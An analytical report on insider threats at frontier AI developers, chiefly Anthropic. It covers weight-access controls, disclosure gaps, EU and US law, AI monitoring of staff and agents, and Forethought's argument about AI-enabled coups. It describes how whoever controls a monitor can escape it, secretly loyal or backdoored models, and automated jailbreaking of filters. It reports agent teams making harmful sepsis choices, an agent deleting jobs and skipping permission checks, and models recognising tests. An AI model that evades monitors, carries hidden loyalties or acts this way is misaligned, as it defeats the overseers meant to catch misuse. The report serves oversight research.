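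By the same arithmetic, a small staff is as likely to keep its leaders' misconduct secret as it is to keep the company's legitimate secrets. If a developer's leaders wanted to train a model to serve them personally, they would need everyone who could recognise what was happening to stay silent. At the FBI rate, the chance that someone would expose the plan within a year is about 11% with 500 such people and about 0.1% with five.

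## What safeguards do AI developers promise, and what does the law require?

A developer can promise a safeguard, report that it uses one, or let an outsider test whether it works. These can differ greatly. After the Snowden leaks, the NSA reported that most of its new security measures were complete, but auditors then found serious gaps in several of them. AI developers have made many promises about insiders and described some of their practices, but there is little sign of public audits. Anthropic discloses the most, so its gaps are also easier to find than its competitors'.

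### Which insiders Anthropic plans for

Anthropic sets out its voluntary safety rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions matched safeguards to what a model could do. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applied to models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it included a security standard meant to protect those models' weights from most attackers.

Anthropic (2026) still publishes the non-binding plans it made for ASL-3 in October 2024. It planned to end standing access to the model weights and grant temporary access only to employees who gave a reason, used a hardware key and got a colleague's approval. It also planned clearance levels for staff, an insider-threat programme and fake model weights to expose anyone who tried to take them.

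Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, the month it began applying ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. They are people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer with little hacking skill counts as sophisticated if they can request access. So the standard covers employees who would first have to break in, such as a skilled hacker in the marketing department, but leaves out those who already have access or can request it.

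Anthropic explains the amendment in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons scenarios that worried it involve many people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company's work, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

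The argument about weapons is plausible, but a single employee could give everybody an unguarded copy of the model by posting the weights online, and Anthropic couldn't undo that the way it can fix a jailbreak. If 50 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a malicious insider in a given year, there would be one new insider every 20 years on average. Most of them would probably sell the weights or keep them secret rather than post them. Anthropic could therefore be right that insiders add little to the risk from terrorists, but this offers little reassurance about an insider who works for a foreign government.

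Critics also disputed who counts as an insider. Cloud companies run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, so their employees may have access to systems that process the weights. One critic guessed that counting these employees as insiders would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The policy also promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but that promise would be much weaker if it didn't cover some of the largest technology companies.

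A defender of the policy replied that people with authorised access are hard to guard against no matter who employs them, and that companies have their own reasons to vet these people and keep their numbers small. The defender added that the main concern with models at this level was terrorists, and that theft by a big technology company would add little to that risk. The defender still agreed to push for clearer wording. The critics seem to be right about the wording, since few readers would take "insider" to include another company's staff, but that doesn't show that theft by another company was likely.

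By February 2026, Anthropic was giving a different reason for the exclusion, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders required security investments beyond what it had achieved. Both reasons can be true, but the newer one is more worrying because it would still apply if a model warranted the protection. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the exclusion was still in place in August, and Anthropic said no leading AI developer could stop such insiders.

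### From commitments to goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the company couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) argues that one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. The company now sets public safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but says they are not hard commitments.

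The most demanding language about insiders is in the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps this recommendation. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, among other things.

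The recommendation applies only once AI could replace all of a developer's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. By then, the developer may have few employees left who could check the CEO. It would be safer to set up controls that depend on independent colleagues while there are still many of them.

### What Anthropic reports doing

Anthropic's February report lists ten security controls. A second employee must approve requests for access to the model weights, and only approved company devices can connect to systems containing them. Employees' devices can run only approved software, and the company centrally monitors for unusual activity.

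Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Anthropic does not give the limit, but if it were ten megabytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than two days, which would give someone time to notice. Users of privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour. This limits what an outsider can do with a stolen login but hardly hinders an insider with their own key.

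Anthropic began tightening these controls in April 2026, when its security team started a company-wide effort. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The document does not give the number of accounts with standing access before or after the reduction.

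Anthropic redacted part of the February entry on second-person approval. Its August report lists ten controls with caveats on six of them, but rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted the caveats and didn't say which six controls they apply to. Withholding these details makes sense for security, because an insider would want to know about any exceptions to the approval rule, but it also means the public can't tell whether there are any.

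Rules about weights also don't stop people from misusing a model. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and that nobody took any weights.

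Vetting and logging had also failed on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Only the data-labelling companies had vetted the contractors, and the setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

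Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all of its own employees. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and the company found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. Monitoring still doesn't cover every employee, so an insider would want to know who is exempt and how to become exempt too.

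### What the other developers disclose

Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards to hold up against malicious actors inside the company as well as outside it. This aim is broader than that of Anthropic's security standard, but it doesn't show what OpenAI does about an employee who is authorised to access the model weights. In August, OpenAI restricted its researchers' use of Astra to higher-security environments, mainly because of what the model might do.

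Google has published more about its access rules than about how they apply to its AI models. Its 2024 account of its live services describes approval by a colleague, temporary access and emergency keys whose use is logged. These would all help protect model weights, but the account doesn't establish how many people must approve copying the weights of a Gemini model. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes measures for the internal use of models that might undermine human control, but these address misbehaviour by the model, not by an employee.

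xAI promised in May 2025 to stop employees from changing Grok's system prompt without review, after someone had bypassed the existing process. The promise covers one quick and visible kind of tampering. Meta took part in an outside assessment in early 2026, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside these companies, so it isn't an assessment of their employees.

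These statements differ too much in what they cover to support a ranking of the five companies on insider risk. Anthropic admits that it can't stop its best-placed insiders, but there is no good reason to assume the others can.

### How much have outsiders checked?

The most detailed independent grading, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers what companies promise. It scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the strictness of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

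Most frameworks contained little about independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and eight scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk. This matters for insider risk because a security team needs someone who can back it when it refuses a senior researcher's request.

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A developer with excellent but unpublished controls would therefore score badly. The grades cover every kind of catastrophic risk, so 34% isn't a score for protection against insiders. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

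Someone from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic also says that about once a year it will have outsiders review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. A full external review of a risk report is required only if the report covers extremely capable models and has significant redactions, although the trust that helps govern Anthropic can request one at any time.

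None of this is a public audit of second-person approval. An auditor could check how often approvers refuse requests, whether the same two colleagues always approve each other's requests, and what happens when someone submits a request that approvers should reject. The NSA's auditors had to visit the sites to find unlocked server racks, because reading the agency's policy would not have revealed them.

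### Would the safeguards work with fewer people?

A safeguard that works at a company with thousands of employees may fail in a small team. The table covers the main measures at Anthropic because its disclosures are the most specific.

| Measure | What is public | With few people available |
|---|---|---|
| Second-person approval for weights | Reported practice, partly redacted | Fails if the only other approver is away or always agrees |
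| Less standing access | Reported practice, without numbers | Limits unnoticed use, but creates more requests to approve |
| Limits on outbound data | Reported practice | Still works if the person it restricts can't change it |
| Hourly login | Reported practice | Still works, but does little against insiders |
| Clearance levels for staff | Plan from 2024 | Becomes cheaper per team, but misses people who turn later |
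| Central logging | Reported practice with gaps | Works only if somebody else reads the logs |
| Anonymous reporting | Promise | Colleagues may easily guess who made the report |

When fewer people can check each other, technical limits are the most reliable safeguard because they don't need a colleague to be available. But someone has to be able to change those limits, and in a small team that may be the person they are supposed to restrict.

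In its public description of second-person approval, Anthropic doesn't give a minimum number of eligible approvers or explain what happens when none is available. Lockouts are common with two approvers and rare with three, so a developer could promise to keep at least three, and preferably five, for each sensitive system. It could also promise to delay non-urgent requests whenever too few approvers are available. It should name deputies in advance, so that an insider can't wait for a strict approver to go on holiday and then choose a friend to approve a request.

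EASA's exemption for flights with very small cabin crews is a warning for AI developers. A developer that waived approval for its smallest teams would also remove the check where the fewest colleagues could notice a problem.

It is even less clear who can grant bypass access. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents from several developers to work out who controls what at a typical AI company. The documents describe access controls in some detail but don't identify who writes the access policy. They identify someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who can restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these jobs internally without saying so.

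This gap could undo the approval rule, because someone who controls the list of approvers can add a friend to it, and someone who can grant bypass access doesn't need an approver. Changes to the list should also need two people, and nobody should be able to grant themselves bypass access. If an emergency makes that impossible, a person outside the team could review the session the next day.

The CEO is a special case because every approver may ultimately report to them. Anthropic promises that complaints about the company breaking its safety policy will go to several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer responsible for the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Version 3.4 of the policy has no such rule for complaints about the CEO, although the board receives quarterly updates on all reports. In March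 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Since July, one of Anthropic's own rules has required it to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, it had to share them with everyone who had regular clearance. Anthropic says that as it grows, some information is too sensitive to share that widely. The change means fewer people can leak a report, but with 200 readers, the company's leaders would still struggle to mislead the public without some employees noticing. A similar minimum for approvers could be much lower and would probably be more useful against theft.

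### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models deals with insiders most directly. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage the company's work. They must also tell the European AI Office about all their security measures and how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, Meta said it would not sign, while xAI said it would sign the chapter on safety and security.

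EU law is less certain to cover models that a company uses only internally. Delaney and colleagues think it arguably does, because the code defines "use" to include the company's own use, but the Act does not settle the question. This matters because employees often get the most capable models first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from being copied or changed by people inside or outside the company. Developers must report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical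 wording on internal use.

Neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer must describe its approach and follow it, but the law doesn't require two approvers or say how many people must be eligible to approve. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that makes precise promises is therefore easier to punish than one that promises "appropriate" controls. This could discourage developers from including details that would help outsiders judge their protection against insiders.

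Under California's law, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. Companies that sign the EU code have between two and 15 days to report serious incidents, depending on severity. But a developer can only report what it knows about, and Google discovered the first of Linwei Ding's uploads 19 months after it happened.

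Whistleblower protection could help with that. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people at the company about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law without facing retaliation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

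The definition leaves out many of the people most likely to notice an insider, such as an infrastructure engineer who sees a strange file transfer. That engineer would still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report suspected crimes. But neither law helps much if the team is so small that everyone knows who made the report.

Congress could replace the state rules. In August 2026, a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal version of the California and New York laws, including reports on internal use. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi objects that the bill would permanently block the states from enforcing their own rules and leave enforcement to one official at the Commerce Department, so nobody else could act if that official didn't want to.

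### A proposal for reporting on internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the April 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues, would fill in much of what the laws leave open. It offers a single report format that should meet EU, California and New York requirements. A developer would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that this use was safe.

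The report would assess insiders by their means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, the developer would test how much more an internal model could help someone build a weapon or attack computers than public models could, and whether the internal model refuses harmful requests from authorised employees. If it helps barely more than public models, a malicious employee gains little by misusing it, but could still steal or sabotage it.

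Motive is harder to measure. Developers would report security violations, describe how they vet staff and, where privacy law allows, state how many people they had flagged as a concern. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as reassuring if the vetting is thorough. But it could also mean that nobody is looking, so regulators would need to know how the company finds such people.

On opportunity, developers would report who has access, how they log its use and which actions need more than one person's approval. They would also hire testers to act as insiders, including one with help from a foreign intelligence service. Testing the safeguards in practice would provide much stronger evidence than a description of the policy. On coercion, the proposal would have developers report whether employees who think someone is targeting them have a confidential way to get help.

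Delaney and colleagues accept that reports can't replace safeguards and are only useful if regulators can assess them. Their list also has a gap that would be easy to fix, because it includes how many people have each kind of access but not how many can approve a request, how often too few approvers are available or who can bypass them. A developer could truthfully report that it requires two people to approve access to the weights, even if only two people were eligible and one of them could override the rule.

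## Can AI systems do the checking, and who controls them?

A developer with too few approvers could hand some of the checking to AI systems, which don't take leave and can read far more than a person can. An AI system can monitor what employees do and refuse their harmful requests. This makes up for missing colleagues only if the system works about as well as they did and the insider can't control it. EASA's researchers set the first of these conditions for replacing a second pilot.

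### AI that monitors employees

Anthropic has perhaps the most specific public plan. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise, includes a goal of keeping central logs that AI would search for signs of insider threats. Anthropic calls the aim an "eyes on everything" state, in which the AI would look for worrying behaviour by other AI systems as well as by people. It wants to prevent theft, sabotage and secret manipulation of training.

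The target date is 1 January 2027. Anthropic listed 12 updates to the roadmap between April and October 2026 without reporting any progress on this goal, and the May version had the same wording and date. Work may well be under way, since the company mostly posts an update when it completes or changes a goal. But Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. If the monitoring is a few months late, agents may be doing much of the research before anyone can monitor it properly.

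To bring the risk back down in the earlier example, where a team is cut from 20 people to five, an AI monitor would have to catch about 86% of the insiders whom the remaining colleagues miss. No one seems to have published a figure for how often any such monitor catches a human insider.

AI has done very well at a related job, finding ways past a model's safety filters. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with people who had competed for rewards by doing the same. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months. This success may not carry over to catching insiders. A developer can tell whether an attack on a filter worked and use the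 results to improve the system, but real insider attacks are rare, so a monitor has few examples to learn from, and nobody knows how many it has missed.

False alarms are a problem for the same reason. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 people for 250 working days a year, and the monitor wrongly flags each of them on one day in 1,000. That makes about 250 false alarms a year, and an innocent employee would come under suspicion about once every four years. If one of the 1,000 is an insider, investigators have to find the one real case among the false alarms, and after months of innocent explanations they may stop looking hard.

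Anthropic does not discuss its employees' privacy in the roadmap. Monitoring could do considerable harm, because a system designed to detect people passing information to outsiders will also tend to detect whistleblowers. A leader who controls the system could use it to identify critics. Employees who suspect this may stop putting their doubts in writing, and the company would then lose some of its remaining informal checks. A central record of all critical work would also be a valuable target for theft.

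A developer could avoid some of this by keeping its confidential reporting channels out of the records and by requiring someone outside management to approve any search that targets a named employee. Both measures would slow an investigation into a real insider threat, but the delay seems worth accepting given how much harm the monitor could do if misused.

### What METR thought of Anthropic's monitoring

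Three METR researchers looked at a related kind of monitoring in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence had.

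This monitoring covers Anthropic's AI agents, so the finding is only indirect evidence of how well the company could monitor its staff. It is still relevant because an insider who works through agents would leave traces in the same records. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report and did not test the monitoring for this review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact parts of the review and, to its credit, did neither.

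The finding should also lower confidence in the other developers. Anthropic publishes more than they do, yet readers of its public report would still have got too favourable an impression. There's no obvious reason why public information about a less open company would be more accurate.

Much monitoring also happens after the event. Anthropic's August risk report distinguishes automated monitoring that examines activity later from measures that block an action, such as restricting what an agent can reach. A warning the next morning may be early enough to save a training run from sabotage, but it is too late if someone has copied the model's weights, however capable the monitor is. AI monitoring therefore can't replace second-person approval or limits on outbound data in preventing weight theft.

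### When the worker and the checker are the same model

If Claude writes the code, reviews it and then searches the records for anything suspicious, one blind spot in Claude could defeat both checks, which is another case of common-cause failure. Anthropic seems less confident in a similar situation. In the August report, it considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if a model's hidden misalignment appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment pervades the model. This may be because a thoroughly misaligned model would be doing some of the monitoring.

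The same report includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Claude models. Claude may be good at finding gaps in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe.

A developer could use another company's model as the checker, but it would have to show a competitor its most sensitive records unless the model's weights are public and the developer can run it on its own computers. The two models might also share some faults, because different developers train on much of the same text. Even so, two models with partly different faults should catch more problems than one model used twice.

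Assigning separate agents to separate jobs doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same tasks, using five Claude models. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and each coder worked on one part without being able to message the others.

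In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The test set contained 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even treating those 27 and no one else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept in return for lower costs.

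The teams made much more dangerous choices than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

A second task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that did well on one task will do well on another.

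To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis software on real data, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams, and the three behaviours accounted for 84% of that difference. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because the agents tended to keep to their own parts of the job and leave the safety of the whole to others.

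The 84% comes from a statistical analysis of what the agents happened to do, so it can't rule out that some other difference between teams and single agents was the cause. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The experiments with possible remedies are better evidence that responsibility matters. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped in most cases. Having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone helped less. Doing both worked best and brought the sepsis teams back level with single agents, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news task.

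Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. This is discouraging for a developer that plans to let AI agents review AI-written code. The experiments included no malicious participants, so they don't show how a team would respond to an insider. But an insider would benefit from the same weakness, since an agent that sees one part of a job may never check what the whole job is for.

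The best remedy, a safety lead that can change any file, also creates a new risk, because it gives very broad access to the lead and to anyone who can rewrite its instructions. A lead that could block changes but not make them would be less dangerous if an insider controlled it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the manager could not edit files but had to approve each coder's work for safety, and it did not reliably help. All five models in the study came from Anthropic, which supported the work through its fellowship programme and has since released more capable models.

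### Whoever controls the monitor can escape it

An insider who can retrain a monitor, change its instructions, decide which records it receives or switch it off doesn't have to fool it. Anthropic has already failed to log one employee's AI use, apparently by accident, which had much the same effect. At a small company, the engineer who maintains the monitor may also be one of the people with the most access to the weights.

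Some protections are fairly simple. Changes to the monitor could require two people, like changes to the list of approvers. The monitor could also send a regular signal to someone outside the team, so that a missing signal would raise an alarm. That person would need the authority to demand an explanation and the technical knowledge to recognise a bad one.

Anthropic is also working on a way to confirm which model produced an output. By October 2026 it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and it had begun attaching digital signatures to all the text its models process internally. The signatures have exposed one rare and harmless glitch. A mature version could stop an insider from quietly replacing the monitor with a more lenient model. It could not show whether the approved model was trained honestly, and someone still has to decide which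 model to approve.

### AI systems that refuse

An insider at a highly automated company would need AI agents' help with most of what they wanted to do, and the agents could decline. People who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and a seizure could fail if enough of them refused. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its model Claude to behave. The constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure needs and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

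An AI agent's refusal is more useful if it is reported. If an agent refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, an insider who tries 50 phrasings has a 92% chance of getting help at least once. If the first refusal alerts a security team that stops the insider, that chance falls to 5%. The developer has to keep a record of refusals because an agent, unlike a human colleague, may not remember them in its next conversation.

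There is little public evidence on whether Claude would refuse an insider at Anthropic. The company says it measures how well every model it assesses follows the constitution, but the constitution covers far more than seizures of power. In its August report, Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that refuses a request that looks like a test might not refuse one that looks like ordinary work.

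Another experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues comes somewhat closer. They asked Claude agents to write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions, predatory lending or manipulating opinion in an election. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the proposals for ethics, using criteria from the constitution. With Opus 4.1, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, even when the instructions were neutral. The gaps were smaller with the other models. When an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had authority over the team, the Opus 4.1 teams wrote more ethical proposals than the single agent did.

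A thousand AI agents may provide far fewer than a thousand independent checks. A thousand soldiers have different upbringings and loyalties, and an officer who persuades one of them still has to persuade the rest. Copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so an argument or deception that works on one will probably work on most of them. But if the model is reliably good, nearly all of the copies will refuse harmful orders. The outcome depends much more on the training they share than on the number of agents.

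The constitution also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even when it believes the people in charge are acting wrongly. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because a faulty model that resisted correction could be very dangerous. But someone who controls training can respond to a refusal by making a model that doesn't refuse. So refusal protects better against an engineer who can only use the models than against one who can retrain them.

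Anyone who trained someone else's model to obey them would leave traces in the training data, so checking the data is one way to catch them. In 2026, Anthropic checked whether a sample of the data and rewards that shape Claude's behaviour were consistent with its constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later check of a sample of the data also found nothing.

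A check against insiders should find nothing in most years, just as most flights land without the second pilot having to take over. Stopping a check because it finds nothing makes sense only if its aim is to catch honest mistakes. Even a small sample can be useful. If an insider altered 100 training examples and the check covered a random 1% of all the data, it would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If it flagged only one in ten of the altered examples it covered, the chance of catching the insider would fall to about 10%.

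### When the insider runs the company

A chief executive can change the rules, dismiss the approvers and order a new version of the monitor. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe where this might lead in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to take control of a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

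Forethought argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, which spreads power among more people. AI systems that can do these jobs could instead be loyal to one leader, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. That leader could then carry out a coup with few human supporters, and strikes would matter less afterwards because AI could do the strikers' work.

This can begin without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would reduce productivity. The resulting system will do unethical things as long as they are legal, which could later include building a hidden loyalty into its successor.

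The second part of the argument concerns such hidden or "secret" loyalties. A secretly loyal model appears to serve its users or the public but advances one person's interests when it can. Forethought imagines a chief executive telling an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation could then build the loyalty into the next, until an army buys military systems that contain it. This part of the argument has held up fairly well. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals until a trigger appears, and IARPA's programme on backdoors found that defenders can't be sure they have removed one.

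Exclusive access to the best models could make both kinds of loyalty more dangerous. A leader might restrict these models to a few people, citing security or productivity, and then use them to design weapons, break into computer systems or plan a political campaign. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. The leader could also use the best models to hide loyalties from auditors who have only weaker ones.

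Forethought wants developers to train models that follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around security. It recommends that independent groups test the models, and that auditors examine the models, the training data and the training code. It also recommends security measures that hold up against senior executives, and wants developers to share their best capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has them to itself.

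Forethought argues that governments should require these measures in contracts or by law, buy military AI from several suppliers, and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers make that necessary.

Forethought accepts that a leader who wants power could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that some, such as government oversight, are outside the leader's control, and that others will be harder to remove once they work well and many people understand the reasons for them. It also thinks many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, and safeguards could keep one from arising.

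### How plausible are the assumptions?

The argument depends on AI that is better than top human experts at planning, hacking and running military systems, along with robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought said that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. Anthropic's estimate that AI may automate large research teams as soon as early 2027 makes the part of the argument about AI companies more urgent. The estimate is much less relevant to robot armies, which would also require factories, money and a government willing to buy them.

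Forethought says that a coup might need only part of the armed forces, since a few battalions have been enough in the past. That strengthens its argument, but a company would still have to get compromised systems past military testers and into those battalions. The step from controlling a company to controlling a country is probably the weakest part of the argument, at least for the next few years. A leader who secretly controlled a top company's models could still do serious harm without taking over a country.

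If auditors can't tell whether a model has a secret loyalty, a leader who wanted one may also be unable to tell whether the training worked, or whether an engineer made the model loyal to someone else. Forethought answers that a leader might go ahead anyway, using AI that only appears obedient, and that the coup could succeed until the AI turned on the leader. This is possible, but the risk would presumably put off a cautious leader.

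Competition also reduces the danger, because if several companies have similar models, one leader's secret advantage is smaller and the other companies have a reason to expose it. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but considers the risk serious even with several.

Finally, the worst-case version of the argument requires that almost no human employee could notice. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in mid-2026, but most of them could not recognise a hidden loyalty in a training run, and the number who could may be quite small. A leader's secret is much less likely to come out if five people know it than if 500 do.

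### Who can check a leader?

A board of directors has the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. If AI had been doing most of the work, their threat would have mattered less and the board might have kept to its decision. For the same reason, a chief executive with an AI workforce has less to fear from employees who object to a secret project.

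Boards also depend heavily on what managers show them. Anthropic gives an unredacted copy of its roadmap to its board, the trust that helps govern it and all full-time employees. As a result, many people know which protections the company still plans to add. But a director can't tell from the roadmap what someone has done to a particular training run. To find out, a board would need its own technical staff, whose access to logs the chief executive couldn't cut off.

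Outside evaluators can have that kind of expertise. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed staff about fifteen times, examined internal data, including headcount and AI usage, and took no payment. With the same access, it could have found out who can approve what, if it had been studying that.

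The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and how much its findings depended on the redacted evidence. That is better than no disclosure, but readers have to trust METR's account of how it weighed the evidence.

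Access like this can still correct the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a claim Anthropic made in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The difference is small, but only an outsider who had seen both versions could point it out.

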